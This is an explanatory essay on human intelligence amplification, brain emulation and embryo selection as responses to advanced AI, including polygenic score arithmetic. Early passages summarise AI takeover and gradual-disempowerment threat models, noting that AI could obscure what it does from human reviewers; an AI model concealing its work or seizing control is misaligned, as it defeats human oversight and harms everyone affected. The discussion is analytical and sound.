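# Human augmentation and digital people as responses to advanced AI

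## What the proposals are and what problem they answer

Human augmentation and digital people are two kinds of proposals for a world in which AI does mental work better than people do. Both would change humans, whereas most responses to that prospect focus on how to train, test and control AI systems, or whether to build them at all. Some researchers want to raise human intelligence through genes, drugs, implants or better tools. Others want to copy human brains into software, so that people could run on computers as AI systems do.

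Both proposals respond to a worry that humans will soon be unable to check what AI does and will stop mattering to what happens. In November 2026, Paul Christiano, who co-invented a training method that made ChatGPT possible, said that he saw a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. He said this in lectures published as *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026). By a takeover he meant that AI systems would make the decisions on Earth as humans do now, and that anyone who tried to stop them would fare like a private citizen trying to stop the US military. He added that no model yields a probability for this and that any number is a personal judgement. He also predicted that large parts of AI development will soon be "extremely hard" for humans to follow, according to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation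 board member says* (2026). People would then need AI to review other AI, and AI can obscure what it is doing.

People could also lose their influence without any takeover. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) notes that in the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of GDP, and pay for labour has made up about 60 per cent for over a century. It argues that the economy mostly provides what humans want because humans do the work, earn the money and spend it. If AI does the work better, wages shrink, and so does people's influence over what the economy produces. A state that relies on taxes from AI profits likewise has little reason to heed its citizens. People could continue to vote and shop while their choices have less and less effect.

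*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes such gradual scenarios for sharing the assumption that AI progress will continue uninterrupted. The scenarios do depend heavily on this assumption, though Christiano, in the lecture that BetaKit covered, saw no evidence of a slowdown in the next four years. Handing work to AI is also not a disaster in itself, since people delegate decisions all the time and keep the means to change the rules. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) therefore defines permanent disempowerment more strictly, as a loss of meaningful influence that people have no realistic way to regain.

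### The main terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all the mental work humans can do. Superintelligence is AI far better than the best humans at nearly all of it. Many people who worry about AI expect superintelligence to follow soon after AGI. *The Problem*, an online essay, gives the usual reasons. AI already writes prose and code orders of magnitude faster than any human, computers can have far more working memory than brains, and engineers can redesign software in ways they can't redesign a brain. A system that caught up with the best scientists would keep these advantages. It could also work on its own successors, a process that the mathematician I. J. Good called an "intelligence explosion" in 1965.

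Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its makers or humanity intend. (Kulveit and colleagues use the word more widely, for how far any system satisfies what people want, so that a market or a government can be aligned too.)

Human augmentation means using biological, electronic or software methods to raise human mental ability above its present range. Some purposes would require strong amplification, which is augmentation large enough to produce many people at or beyond the level of today's best minds.

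*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) describes whole brain emulation as scanning a particular brain in detail and building a software model so faithful that it behaves in essentially the same way as the original. Each running copy of the model is called an emulation. The term comes from computer science, where a simulation mimics only a system's outward results and an emulation also mimics their inner causes.

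Sandberg and Bostrom also give a stricter version. Suppose a system's state x(t) changes by the rule x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), where I is the input, and its output is O(t) = g(x(t)). A second system with its own rule F simulates the first if it gives the same outputs, within some tolerance, when it starts from nearly the same state and receives the same inputs. It emulates the first if F and f are also the same rule, up to a one-to-one relabelling of the states. A model of a brain probably cannot meet this standard, because brain dynamics are probably chaotic (even three neurons can form a chaotic system) and any small initial error would grow. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a softer test, in which the model's error stays below the level of noise the brain already tolerates. The copy would then diverge from the original, but only in ways the original might have changed on its own.

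The distinction matters more now that chatbots can imitate particular people. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) describes a language model trained on someone's diary. The model could reproduce the writer's style and opinions convincingly, but a diary contains too little information to determine the brain of the person who wrote it. Asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, the model would most likely invent one, whereas an emulation would either recall the memory or report that it had none.

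A digital person is a person who runs on a computer. Karnofsky's *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal* (2021) uses the term for copied humans and for beings quite unlike present humans, provided that they still count as humanity's "descendants". He mostly assumes that digital people would be conscious and have human rights, but both assumptions are open to dispute.

### Four jobs

Supporters of augmentation as a response to AI want it for different purposes. Some want people who can solve alignment. Others want people who can supervise AI, or at least keep pace with it. A third group hopes that enhanced or digital humans could take AI's place as the next step in intelligence, and some writers are thinking about who will make up the population of the far future. A method of augmentation can be well suited to one of these purposes and useless for another.

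Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two of the best-known advocates of halting AI development, argue for making humans smarter so that they can solve alignment in *Why would making humans smarter help?*, a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They think the problem is solvable in principle, but that today's researchers, like alchemists, cannot tell a sound theory from an exciting one. They argue that handing the problem to AI would not help, because an AI able to solve it would be dangerous and nobody could check its answer. People "one or two steps" beyond Einstein or John von Neumann might notice their own errors before those errors did harm. Such people would also have much the same brains and emotions as everyone else, which is why Yudkowsky and Soares call humans "pre-aligned". They admit that a team of geniuses might grab power, and they want visibly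 altruistic candidates, slow enhancement and a well-designed institution around the work.

Brain research could also serve the same purpose less directly through partial emulation, software that reproduces some of the brain's working principles without reproducing a person. Zanichelli and colleagues report that some people hope to build AI whose architecture mirrors the human brain's, which might make its behaviour easier to align with human values.

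Supervising AI is harder than solving alignment, because the supervisors must keep up while AI is still advancing. Yudkowsky and Soares do not think their enhanced researchers could keep up. They expect the researchers to need years or decades of work after AI development has stopped, and they say explicitly that the plan cannot run alongside an AI race. Much of the difficulty is speed. In *Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge imagined a mind that thinks a million times faster than its keepers. Such a mind would do a year of human thinking in about 32 seconds. Genetic enhancement might make a human overseer wiser, but she would still think at roughly the speed of a biological brain.

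People who care most about keeping pace therefore look to other routes. One is the brain-computer interface, a device that reads signals from the brain, writes signals to it, or does both. OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) presents such devices as a natural way for anyone to interact with AI. That may well be true, but a faster connection would mainly help people tell an AI system what they want, which is easier than judging whether its work is sound. Emulation looks better suited to keeping pace, at least in theory, since Karnofsky thinks digital people might run thousands or millions of times faster than humans. Eon Systems, a San Francisco company that works on brain emulation, says its purpose is to help humans flourish "in a world with superintelligence".

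A more ambitious idea is to use enhanced humans instead of AI. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who works on human intelligence amplification, argued for this in *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025), writing as tsvibt. People say they want AGI because it would cure diseases, advance science and make everyone richer. He reasons that if millions of human geniuses were already doing those things, there would be less motive to gamble on AGI and less public excuse for it. The argument seems right about the public excuse but is weaker on motive, because companies and states also build AI to get ahead of one another. Vinge thought that pressure was so strong that a ban would merely ensure that someone else got there first.

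Emulation could replace AI more literally, as software intelligence derived from a human brain. The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that promotes emerging technologies, raised this possibility when it announced its *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023), describing such software as "human-aligned simply by being based directly on human brains". The organisers asked whether a concerted effort could speed up emulation enough for aligned digital minds to exist before unaligned AGI did. They said this would require that AGI not be extremely close, that money and effort could speed emulation up a good deal, and that the hurry not create new dangers. One such danger, already familiar, was that the neuroscience might help people build AGI sooner.

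Emulation could serve its far-future purpose even if it arrives after advanced AI. Karnofsky points out that digital people could live anywhere computers can run, so they could settle the galaxy far more easily than biological humans, and in enormous numbers. He expects advances in AI to come first and lead quickly to digital people. An emulation that first runs ten years after superintelligence arrives would be too late to help solve alignment, but it could still be an ancestor of most of the people who ever live.

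### Where the ideas came from

The older tradition began with tools. Douglas Engelbart, a computer researcher at SRI in California, defined augmentation as increasing a person's ability to approach, understand and solve complex problems. His example in *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962) was an architect who designs a building on a computer screen three feet across. Engelbart listed four means of augmentation (artifacts, language, methodology and training) and wanted to pursue the quickest gains first, then use them to speed up the next ones. He doubted that intelligence was what held people back, so his view differs somewhat from that of people who now want to edit genes. In 1993 Vinge listed four sources of superhuman intelligence: computers, networks together with their users, close human-computer interfaces, and biology. He said he would be surprised if it arrived before 2005 or after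 2030. He thought amplifying human intelligence was probably "a much easier road" than pure AI, because humans already embody the solutions to the hardest problems. He had hoped it would also be safer, but decided it was not, because enhanced individuals would form "a rather sinister elite", with an evolved taste for deadly competition that a mind built from scratch might lack. The economist Robin Hanson proposed in *If Uploads Come First* (1994) that emulations, which he called uploads, might arrive before human-level AI. Programmers can move software to a new machine without understanding it, as long as they understand the language it is written in, and he thought the same might hold for brains.

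Sandberg and Bostrom turned that thought into a research plan after a workshop in Oxford in May 2007. They considered emulation a better-defined goal than AI, since nobody could measure how far away AI was. Their reasons for studying it were scientific, economic, personal and philosophical, and did not include protection from AI. That had become a leading reason by 2023, when the Foresight Institute held its workshop because many people had come to expect AGI sooner. The field is still small. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people work directly on brain emulation. Interfaces attract far more money. Merge Labs, which the OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman co-founded, raised $252 million in its seed round, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI invests in Merge Labs*. Expectations for emulation have also risen. Muir (2026) reports in an Allen Institute article, *How far are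 we from a human brain simulation*, that scientists could re-create a small animal's brain function within several years and that human emulation might come "in our lifetime". Not everyone shares these expectations. Wright's article on Eon Systems' first results, *Could This AI-Simulated Brain Lead to Human Mind-Uploading?*, ran on the news site Gizmodo under the line "We're not holding our breath."

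The table sets out the main routes with the jobs that their supporters have in mind.

| Route | What it changes | Job its supporters give it |
|---|---|---|
| Selecting or editing embryos | Genes | Solve alignment during a long halt in AI; weaken the case for building AGI |
| Drugs and other treatments for adults | The adult brain | The same, without waiting for children to grow up |
| Brain-computer interfaces | The adult brain, through an added device | Keep pace with AI |
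| Software and AI assistants | Tools | Handle problems too complex for unaided people; keep pace with AI |
| Whole brain emulation | The material the mind runs on | Replace AI with human-based software; keep pace with AI; populate the far future |

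## The case for and against making people smarter before superintelligence

Yudkowsky and Soares want to make humans smarter, but they don't expect smarter humans to keep up with AI. In *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?*, another page on their book's website, they answer "No." They compare enhanced people to cyborg horses. Someone could in principle build a cyborg horse as fast as a racing car, but nobody could have built one to match the Model T with the technology of 1908, even with a twenty-year head start. They think brain-computer interfaces face the same problem. Screens already deliver words in a form the brain handles well, so an interface that beat reading would have to work directly with a person's thoughts, beliefs and skills. Scientists are a long way from knowing how the brain stores those, and if they began to find out, AI researchers might be the first to use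 the partial findings.

The proposal therefore depends on a pause, an enforced halt or long delay in building more capable general AI. Yudkowsky and Soares would begin the pause by shutting down frontier AI companies. They call enhancement the most promising of several ways to use the time, but say it is very uncertain whether it would work. They are happy to cooperate with people who want the shutdown but dislike enhancement.

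### Why smarter people and not just more people

Yudkowsky and Soares think the cheaper plan of using the pause to hire many more unaugmented researchers would fail. In most sciences, experiments eventually refute a wrong theory, and the field can recover even though some supporters may cling to the theory until they die. In their view, alignment couldn't recover this way, because a superintelligence with the wrong goals would kill the people who might have learned from the error. Researchers would need to know that their theory was right before the first real test.

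More people would help a lot if their mistakes were independent. If ten reviewers each have a 50 per cent chance of missing a fatal flaw, and their errors are independent, all ten will miss it only about once in a thousand cases. But the alchemists, whom Yudkowsky and Soares use as their example, all lacked the same knowledge and all wanted gold, so another thousand of them would mostly have produced more recipes that didn't work. Yudkowsky and Soares want more people like Einstein, who worked out general relativity from slight evidence, long before anyone could compare clocks on satellites with clocks on the ground. They hope that people a step or two beyond him would expect an idea to work only when it does.

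The argument for making people smarter first rests on the hope that they would also have better judgement, but its proponents give no evidence that the two rise together at very high levels of intelligence. Einstein spent roughly his last thirty years on a unified field theory that never worked. The argument also depends on the first AI failure being final. If weaker AI systems go wrong in the same ways as stronger ones, researchers can learn from failures they survive, which makes a large number of ordinary researchers much more useful.

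### Would brainpower favour good outcomes?

Benson-Tilsen makes a broader case that doesn't depend on a team of geniuses. His first premise is that good outcomes take more precision than bad ones. Anyone with a knife can cut into a patient, but a surgeon has to know where to cut, what to do next and how to look after the patient afterwards. It is also easier to make a pile of nuclear material melt down than to get usable power from it.

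His second premise is that people who aim at good outcomes get fewer attempts. Someone trying to build any AGI can try again after each failure, but he thinks someone trying to build a safe one gets only one attempt, because an unsafe AGI would kill everyone. That person must rely on theory and foresight, which take more thought than trial and error. His last premise is that humanity is short of ideas, since nobody knows how to align AGI or how to persuade nearly everyone not to build it for a century. He concludes that extra brainpower would help people achieve very good things more than it would help them cause very bad ones.

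His premises don't quite establish his conclusion. They support the claim that good outcomes need more ideas, but smarter people could still bring bad outcomes within reach first. In an invented example, smarter people might take humanity from having 10 per cent of the ideas needed for safe AGI to 20 per cent, and from 80 to 100 per cent of those needed for unsafe AGI. The result depends on which problems they work on and how much progress they make.

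Benson-Tilsen's second argument is that abundance reduces the danger from AI. Besides weakening the motive to build AGI, it would give society more attention to spare for monitoring AI developers and negotiating treaties. He cites as evidence the centuries-long trend towards better health, more leisure and less war, which he thinks may come from industrial wealth. The trend is real, but the same wealth also pays for data centres. He also suspects that some gifted children drift into AI research because school stifles them or other children bully them, and that they would be less drawn to it if they had more peers. He calls this speculative and says the share could be 4 per cent or 40 for all he knows.

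He also thinks smarter AI researchers would see the danger for themselves, just as someone who has played with exponentials since childhood knows to be afraid when the first thousand cases of a pandemic appear. He admits that very smart people can deceive themselves, but he thinks this is harder when a danger feels near and concrete, and that understanding a danger makes it feel that way. Researchers would also face more social pressure. They can now dismiss critics as people who don't understand the technology, but that would be harder if many people who plainly understood it better were telling them to stop.

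A commenter on *HIA and X-risk part 2* (2026), Benson-Tilsen's collection of arguments against his own work, answered this by estimating that about 11 million people have an IQ above 145 and pointing out that almost none of them are trying to do anything about the risk from AI. The commenter gave the mathematician Terence Tao as an example, and concluded that intelligence does surprisingly little for strategic competence. Benson-Tilsen objected that the estimate applied IQ norms from rich, healthy countries to the whole world. The commenter then cut it to six or seven million, which hardly changes the argument. On the main point, Benson-Tilsen said he was still thinking it through, but expected to conclude that amplifying intelligence and influencing other traits were both valuable. He could fairly add that an IQ of 145, which about one person in 740 reaches, is far below the level he is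 aiming for. But the lack of interest among the millions already at that level counts against him, and it is still the best evidence anyone in this debate has offered on the question.

### The reversal test

Benson-Tilsen's shortest argument borrows a method from the philosophers Bostrom and Ord (2006). In *The Reversal Test*, they suspected that much opposition to enhancement came from status quo bias, an irrational preference for things as they are. They cited a survey that asked Californian electricity customers to choose among combinations of price and reliability. About 60 per cent of those with reliable service chose to keep what they had, as did 58 per cent of those with unreliable service. Fewer than 6 per cent of either group chose what the other group had.

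The test applies to people who think that raising a quantity, such as average intelligence, would have bad consequences overall. If they think lowering it would also be bad, they must explain why the present level can't be improved on. If they have no explanation, they are probably biased. On a graph of how good the consequences are at each level of average intelligence, their view puts humanity at a local peak, where a small step in either direction makes things worse. Most points on a curve are not peaks, so this would be quite a coincidence.

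A critic can still have a good explanation, and Bostrom and Ord consider four. The first is that evolution might already have found the best level of intelligence, as it probably has found the best size for the heart relative to the body. They reply that brains evolved for life without books, when food was scarce and the birth canal limited the size of a baby's head. The second is that the transition might be too disruptive, as a switch to metric units might be in the United States, but they note that the disruption happens once and the benefits last. The third is risk, though smarter people might prevent disasters as well as cause them. The fourth is that morality concerns only people who will exist anyway, so nobody has a duty to create cleverer ones. Bostrom and Ord reply that those people would still gain from a younger generation better able to cure diseases and to care for them in old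 age.

Bostrom and Ord also offer a stronger version of the reversal test, called the double reversal test. Imagine that a poison in the water supply is about to lower everyone's intelligence, and that a permanent gene therapy would exactly make up for the loss. Most people would take the therapy. Years later the poison starts to disappear, so everyone is about to become smarter than before. Hardly anyone would want to add more poison to prevent this. It is then hard to see why people who were never poisoned should refuse the same therapy.

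Bostrom and Ord's reversal test does little more than shift the burden of proof. They assume a safe and affordable method, and they leave open whether some moral rule forbids using it. They also concede that the test is weaker for very large changes, since a wide range of values is more likely to contain an optimum than a narrow one. Some opponents of enhancement pass the test. For example, Michael Sandel, a philosopher who objects to parents controlling their children's traits, seems to think that parents already have too much control.

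Benson-Tilsen applies the test to AI in three steps. Making people less smart would not reduce the risk, today's level is unlikely to be the best one, and so making people smarter would probably reduce it. He acknowledges that this isn't really a proof. The first step is the weak one because AGI, unlike an asteroid, can only come from a species clever enough to build it, so someone could consistently believe that a less intelligent humanity would be safer from it. His own list of harms includes a second objection, that laws and customs have adapted to people as they are now, and a fast change could break whatever ability society has to restrain dangerous technology. Bostrom and Ord would probably call that a transition cost, but lasting benefits cannot make up for a transition that ends in extinction.

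### Seven standard deviations

Benson-Tilsen's goal in *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* (2024) is to have many people whose cognitive ability is seven standard deviations above the mean. He thinks getting safely through the creation of AGI will probably require solving philosophical problems that the present population can't solve in the few decades available. He doesn't aim higher because changing the process that creates humans carries many risks.

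On a normal curve, about one person in a billion is at least six standard deviations above the mean, and about one in a trillion is at least seven above it. A world of eight billion people should have around eight people at six or more, and has roughly a 1 per cent chance of having anyone at seven or more. On the usual IQ scale, with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, seven standard deviations above is an IQ of 205.

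An IQ of 205 probably does not mean much, because IQ is essentially a ranking. Test makers give a test to a large sample and assign scores to fit a normal curve, so a score of 130 means that someone did better than about 98 per cent of people. To give 205 the same kind of meaning, they would need a sample of around a trillion. Intelligence also has no natural unit. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* points out that cognitive ability has many dimensions, and that nobody has a good overall measure for comparing different organisms. Benson-Tilsen partly avoids the problem by writing of "cognitive capabilities", which include wisdom, taste and judgement. But he also says that in practice people will raise IQ, because they can measure it. His goal makes more sense as a description of people who can do what nobody now can than as a score.

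It is also much more ambitious than the gains he usually discusses. In his list of harms, he describes strong amplification as an increase of perhaps 30 or 50 IQ points. If a method added 50 points to the scores of a million children who would otherwise have had the usual spread, about 120 of them would pass seven standard deviations, assuming the normal curve holds that far out. With 30 points, the expected number would be less than one. This helps explain why he isn't satisfied with small gains. He also argues in *FAQ why not develop weak human intelligence amplification* that the hard part is having good grounds to think a method raises general intelligence at all, and that a method with such grounds can probably be made strong anyway.

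### Would the extra talent build AI?

Several people have asked Benson-Tilsen whether smarter people would build dangerous AI sooner. *HIA and X-risk part 2* sets out this objection at length, though he warns that he doesn't believe many of the listed reasons as stated. He divides AI research into "Red" work, which runs proven ideas at enormous scale, and "Blue" work, which looks for new ideas. Smarter people would speed up Blue work most, because a shortage of ideas holds it back. Blue work is also harder to regulate, because a government can find a data centre by its power use but can't easily find someone working out ideas with an ordinary computer. Red work would attract some of the smarter people too, since it offers money and status and already attracts people who have heard the warnings.

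Alignment might gain less than capabilities research from the same people. A researcher who wants to make AI more capable can try something, see whether it works and combine it with other methods. Alignment researchers don't yet have the systems that worry them most, and much of their progress consists of learning which approaches can't work. Newcomers have to learn those lessons before they are much use, so extra people add less. Regulation might gain least of all. Persuading officials takes legwork and time, and most of the officials and voters involved are already alive and would get little or no amplification. Boosting everyone equally wouldn't fix this, because if alignment is losing a race against AI capabilities, speeding up both makes it lose sooner.

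Benson-Tilsen first replies that a society which steers its smartest people into dangerous work has a hard problem, and that solving hard problems takes brainpower. This is true, but the harm could easily come before the solution. He also doubts the sincerity of critics who think society uses intelligence for bad ends but don't spend their time fixing society, though they could be right even if they are insincere.

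The pause is a better reply. If governments have stopped frontier AI development, a brilliant recruit has nowhere to train a frontier model. But a halt that works by controlling data centres would leave Blue research mostly unrestricted. Thirty years of that research, with a generation of geniuses taking part, might produce ideas that let people build AGI on hardware nobody monitors. Anyone who wants both a pause and smarter people probably needs restrictions on research as well as on computing power, and the research restrictions would be much harder to enforce.

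### Access, power and changing values

Some critics doubt that higher intelligence would do any good if everyone had it. Bostrom and Ord quote Søren Holm, who asked what the status of Eton, Oxford and Cambridge would be if everybody could go there, and Kean Birch, who argued that when all parents raise their children's intelligence, no child gains an advantage over another. Both treat intelligence as a way to outcompete other people. That is part of its value, but intelligence also has benefits that don't depend on having more of it than others, such as helping people find cures for diseases.

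The opposite worry is that only the rich would have cognitive enhancement. Bostrom and Ord ask whether the world would improve if the rich suffered slight brain damage, and whether it would have been better for nobody to learn to read when only elites could. These are good questions, but they admit that their argument has a gap. Moving someone in the middle up or down makes society less equal, so on equality alone that person's present position is better than a higher or lower one.

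Benson-Tilsen assumes in his list of harms that amplification would be open to everyone. He thinks that restricting it to good people would be largely unworkable, and that trying to do so would cause justified conflict. When he presented his case to the effective altruism movement in *New cause area* (2026), a commenter pointed out that inventors don't control what they invent. If Bulgarians took up genetic enhancement and Romanians banned it, the commenter wrote, history suggests that the Bulgarians would come to see the Romanians as inferior and treat them accordingly. Benson-Tilsen answered that enhanced children would vary widely, so no clear line would separate them from others. He also wants the technology to be cheap and legal, and to appear first in a liberal and diverse democracy. His point about variety is plausible for gains of 30 points, but not for people at a level nobody has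 ever reached.

Another commenter objected to having the discussion at all, seeing any such proposal as eugenics, which drives away people from groups that eugenicists persecuted. Benson-Tilsen replied that he opposes coercion, has no interest in comparing ancestry groups, and wants to offer tools to individual parents. He puts public support for using such tools at very roughly 45 per cent for preventing disease and 30 per cent for raising intelligence.

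Open access wouldn't prevent an early concentration of power, because the first enhanced people would be few. They might form a close community, share the same blind spots and persuade everyone else to trust them with AGI. They might also be unrepresentative, since parents who are first to use a controversial technology may be unusually reckless or overconfident, and may raise their children to be the same. Yudkowsky and Soares want visibly altruistic candidates, but Benson-Tilsen has ruled out selecting people for their morals. He argues instead that if amplification is widely available, the moral majority also becomes better at restraining the few who would misuse it. That might work eventually, but it does little to reduce the risk from the first few thousand enhanced people.

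Enhancement also risks value drift, a gradual change in what people care about, away from what they would earlier have endorsed. Societies have long experience of teaching values to ordinary children and noticing when adults lie or deceive themselves. Benson-Tilsen worries that these methods would fail on people far smarter than anyone before them. Besides their point about shared brains and emotions, Yudkowsky and Soares reply that enhanced researchers would only have to be smart enough to design a safe superintelligence, and would not have to stay sane while turning into one. Bostrom and Ord add that children change profoundly as they grow up, and nobody thinks this is bad for them. These are fair replies for modest enhancement. But children grow up among adults who have already been through the same changes, and the first people at seven standard deviations would have nobody like that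 around them.

### Intelligence without wisdom

Benson-Tilsen asks readers to imagine a three-year-old who suddenly has the strength of an adult. This would be a disaster unless the child also gained an adult's self-control. Methods that raise IQ might do similar harm to humanity by making people more capable but no wiser.

Wisdom is also hard to measure, which makes this worse. One commenter on the essay wanted a "WQ test", an IQ test for wisdom, but noted that nobody has one. Without one, it is hard to find out which genes or treatments affect wisdom, or whether a method that raises IQ also raises wisdom. In *New cause area*, a commenter suggested offering free cognitive enhancement only to people who also accepted a moral upgrade, but admitted that someone would have to decide what counts as moral improvement. Benson-Tilsen thinks it might be good to let people influence their own traits,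 such as kindness, but he too worries about coercion.

His main reply is that wisdom and judgement are themselves difficult mental tasks, so more brainpower should improve them, and it probably does to some extent. But he also lists patience, humility and the ability to find flaws in one's own ideas among the things alignment research depends on, and says they correlate less closely with IQ than technical skill does. This matters most for Yudkowsky and Soares, because they hope enhanced researchers will have those qualities. If the available methods raised only test scores, they might produce researchers who work faster but are no better at finding flaws in their own ideas.

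### Who pays for the work

The Survival and Flourishing Fund is one of the few funders that have set aside money for this purpose. It opened a 2026 grant round for "Human Self-Enhancement and Empowerment" with an estimated budget of $2 million to $4 million. The round covers research on the technologies and philosophical work on how people should use them. Benson-Tilsen helps recommend which applicants should get grants. The money comes from Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype and an early investor in the AI companies DeepMind and Anthropic. Estonian World's *Estonian tech pioneer Jaan Tallinn named to the TIME100 Philanthropy list* (2026) reports that he has helped direct about $150 million through the fund to more than 300 projects.

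The fund's reasons differ from those of Yudkowsky and Soares. Its announcement describes enhancement as a way for humans "to keep pace with AI, both economically and ecologically", a goal Yudkowsky and Soares call doomed. Both could still support the same laboratory, since better gene editing serves either purpose, but they would disagree about whether it would help without a pause.

The budget is about a tenth of the $20 million to $40 million that the fund expected to distribute across all its 2026 rounds. The final sum may be higher, since the fund's main 2024 round came to $19.86 million, above its estimate of $5 million to $15 million, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*. The fund planned to announce the enhancement grants by the end of November 2026, but no public list of recipients had turned up by early December.

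## Selecting and editing genes for intelligence

Embryo selection is the one genetic method of raising intelligence that parents can already buy. During in vitro fertilisation (IVF), a clinic fertilises several eggs in a laboratory, and some companies now rank the embryos by predicted IQ. Choosing the top one adds a few IQ points on average. Benson-Tilsen wants methods that add 50 or more, but these would rely on the same predictions.

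### How a polygenic score works

A polygenic score is a prediction of a trait made by adding up the small effects of many genetic variants. Researchers start with DNA and test results from hundreds of thousands of people. At each place where human genomes commonly differ, they estimate how much better people with one version do than people with the other. The score for a new person, or an embryo, is then

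S = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₘxₘ

where each x is the number of copies of a variant (0, 1 or 2) and each w is its estimated effect. No single variant matters much. Benson-Tilsen's long survey of the field, *Methods for strong human germline engineering* (2025), puts nearly all effects on IQ below half a point.

Geneticists usually rate a score by the share of the variation between people that it explains, which is the square of its correlation with the trait. *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* (Karavani, Zuk and colleagues, 2019) tested a score for IQ that explained 4.3 per cent. By 2024 Benson-Tilsen could cite one that explained over 12 per cent, a correlation of about 0.35.

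These figures come from comparing strangers, and scores predict less well between siblings. Siblings share much of their DNA, so their scores vary only half as much as strangers' scores. Some of the correlation among strangers also isn't caused by a person's own genes. A variant that is common in a rich region with good schools will look like a variant for intelligence even if it does nothing. Parents' genes can also affect how they bring up their children, including through variants the children didn't inherit.

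Comparing siblings removes most of this confusion, because each child inherits a random selection of each parent's variants. *Family-GWAS reveals effects of environment and mating on genetic associations* (2025) used such comparisons to study 34 traits and found that influences other than people's own genes contributed substantially to the results for 27 of them. Parents choosing between embryos would raise any of them in the same home, so only the part of the prediction that holds up between siblings can help them choose.

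It is unclear how much of the genetic prediction of intelligence holds up within families. In *Genetic associations between non-cognitive skills and academic achievement over development* (2024), a genetic score for cognitive skills lost more than a third of its power to predict school achievement when tested within families. Herasight, a company that sells embryo testing, reports in *Within-family validation of a new polygenic predictor of general cognitive ability* that its own score lost only about an eighth.

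### Choosing the best of ten embryos

The average benefit of choosing the top-scoring embryo, compared with choosing one at random, is

expected gain = (expected maximum of n standard normal draws) × r × 15/√2

Here n is the number of embryos and r is the score's correlation with IQ. The 15 is the standard deviation of IQ, and dividing by √2 accounts for the narrower spread of scores among siblings. The best of ten random draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. A score that explains 12 per cent of the variation has an r of about 0.35, so the gain is 1.54 × 0.35 × 10.6, or about 5.7 points.

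That calculation assumes that a one-point difference in the score predicts as large a difference in intelligence between siblings as between strangers. If the prediction is an eighth weaker within families, the gain falls to 5.0 points, and if it is a third weaker, the gain falls to 3.8.

Herasight measured the within-family figure for its own score. In 4,642 pairs of siblings from UK Biobank, a large British health database, a difference of one standard deviation in the score corresponded to an average difference of 0.355 standard deviations on an intelligence test. Using 0.355 for r in the formula gives 5.8 points. The company prefers a higher figure because the UK Biobank test has only 13 questions, and people who take it twice often get rather different results. This noise makes any predictor look less accurate than it is. After correcting for it and averaging in results from a smaller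 group of American children, the company estimates 0.448, which gives 7.3 points. This standard correction seems reasonable here, since parents presumably care about ability rather than the result of a two-minute test.

| Embryos | Best draw (standard deviations) | Gain with a 12% score, no loss within families | Gain with Herasight's corrected figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 2.1 points | 2.7 points |
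| 5 | 1.16 | 4.3 | 5.5 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 5.7 | 7.3 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 9.2 | 11.9 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 11.9 | 15.4 |

Most couples will be near the top of the table, because a typical IVF cycle produces about five usable embryos, according to Karavani and colleagues. By the age of 40, about 60 per cent of a woman's embryos have the wrong number of chromosomes, and the embryo with the best score may not implant. Selecting for other traits as well reduces the gain further. Parents who give equal weight to four unrelated traits gain half as much in each as they would by selecting for it alone.

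### From a forecast to a product

The first serious estimates were higher than today's. Shulman and Bostrom (2014), in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*, estimated that choosing among ten embryos would add about 11.5 IQ points. Karavani and colleagues point out that this assumed a predictor that captured all of the genetic influence on IQ, and no such predictor existed. Even with this high estimate, Shulman and Bostrom expected embryo selection alone to have significant but probably not drastic effects over the next 50 years. They thought very large changes would need eggs and sperm made from stem cells.

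Five years later, Karavani and colleagues tested selection using real genetic scores. They randomly paired the genomes of 919 young Greek men to make 500 couples, simulated ten embryos for each, and found an average gain of about 3 IQ points, or 2.5 with five embryos. They had no adult IVF children to study, so they tested height scores in 28 real families with up to 20 adult children each. The child with the highest score was the tallest in only seven families, and in five was shorter than the sibling average. The average gain matched the theory, but an individual couple could easily have gained nothing.

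The same authors expected that a 7-point gain from selecting among ten embryos would require genetic studies of around ten million people. Herasight already reports a gain of about that size, using data from far fewer people. It says it achieved this largely by trying many ways of scoring each of UK Biobank's cognitive tests and keeping the version with the strongest genetic signal.

Outsiders cannot fully check how strong Herasight's score is, because the company keeps the algorithm secret. One of the paper's three reviewers wanted the journal to reject it for that reason. The editor accepted it, but wrote that outsiders could not verify the variance figures without the algorithm. The paper also repeats its main analyses with a score built from public data. Those results support the claim that a cognitive score keeps most of its predictive power within families, but they are weaker evidence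 that Herasight's own score is as strong as the company reports.

The geneticist Sasha Gusev is much less impressed by embryo selection. In *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, he takes 14 per cent as the most that any such score could explain within families. That caps the gain from choosing among ten embryos at about 6 points, and he notes that one person's results on two IQ tests a month apart differ by 8 points on average. Herasight's figure of 7.3 points exceeds his limit mostly because it is corrected for noisy tests. The uncorrected figure is equivalent to 12.6 per cent, just under the limit. If the tests behind Gusev's 14 per cent were as noisy as UK Biobank's, the same correction would raise his limit to about 23 per cent, or nearly 8 points. The two sides therefore roughly agree on the size of the gain, and disagree mainly about whether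 6 or 8 points is worth having.

Other sellers' figures are similar. *How to Make Superbabies*, an essay by supporters of the technology, puts the benefit of a service from the company Heliospect at 3 to 7 IQ points. The formula gives that range for a 12 per cent score and three to twenty embryos, so the claim is believable if the score works as well within families. Services that include IQ screening cost up to $50,000, according to a UC Davis magazine article that cites the Wall Street Journal.

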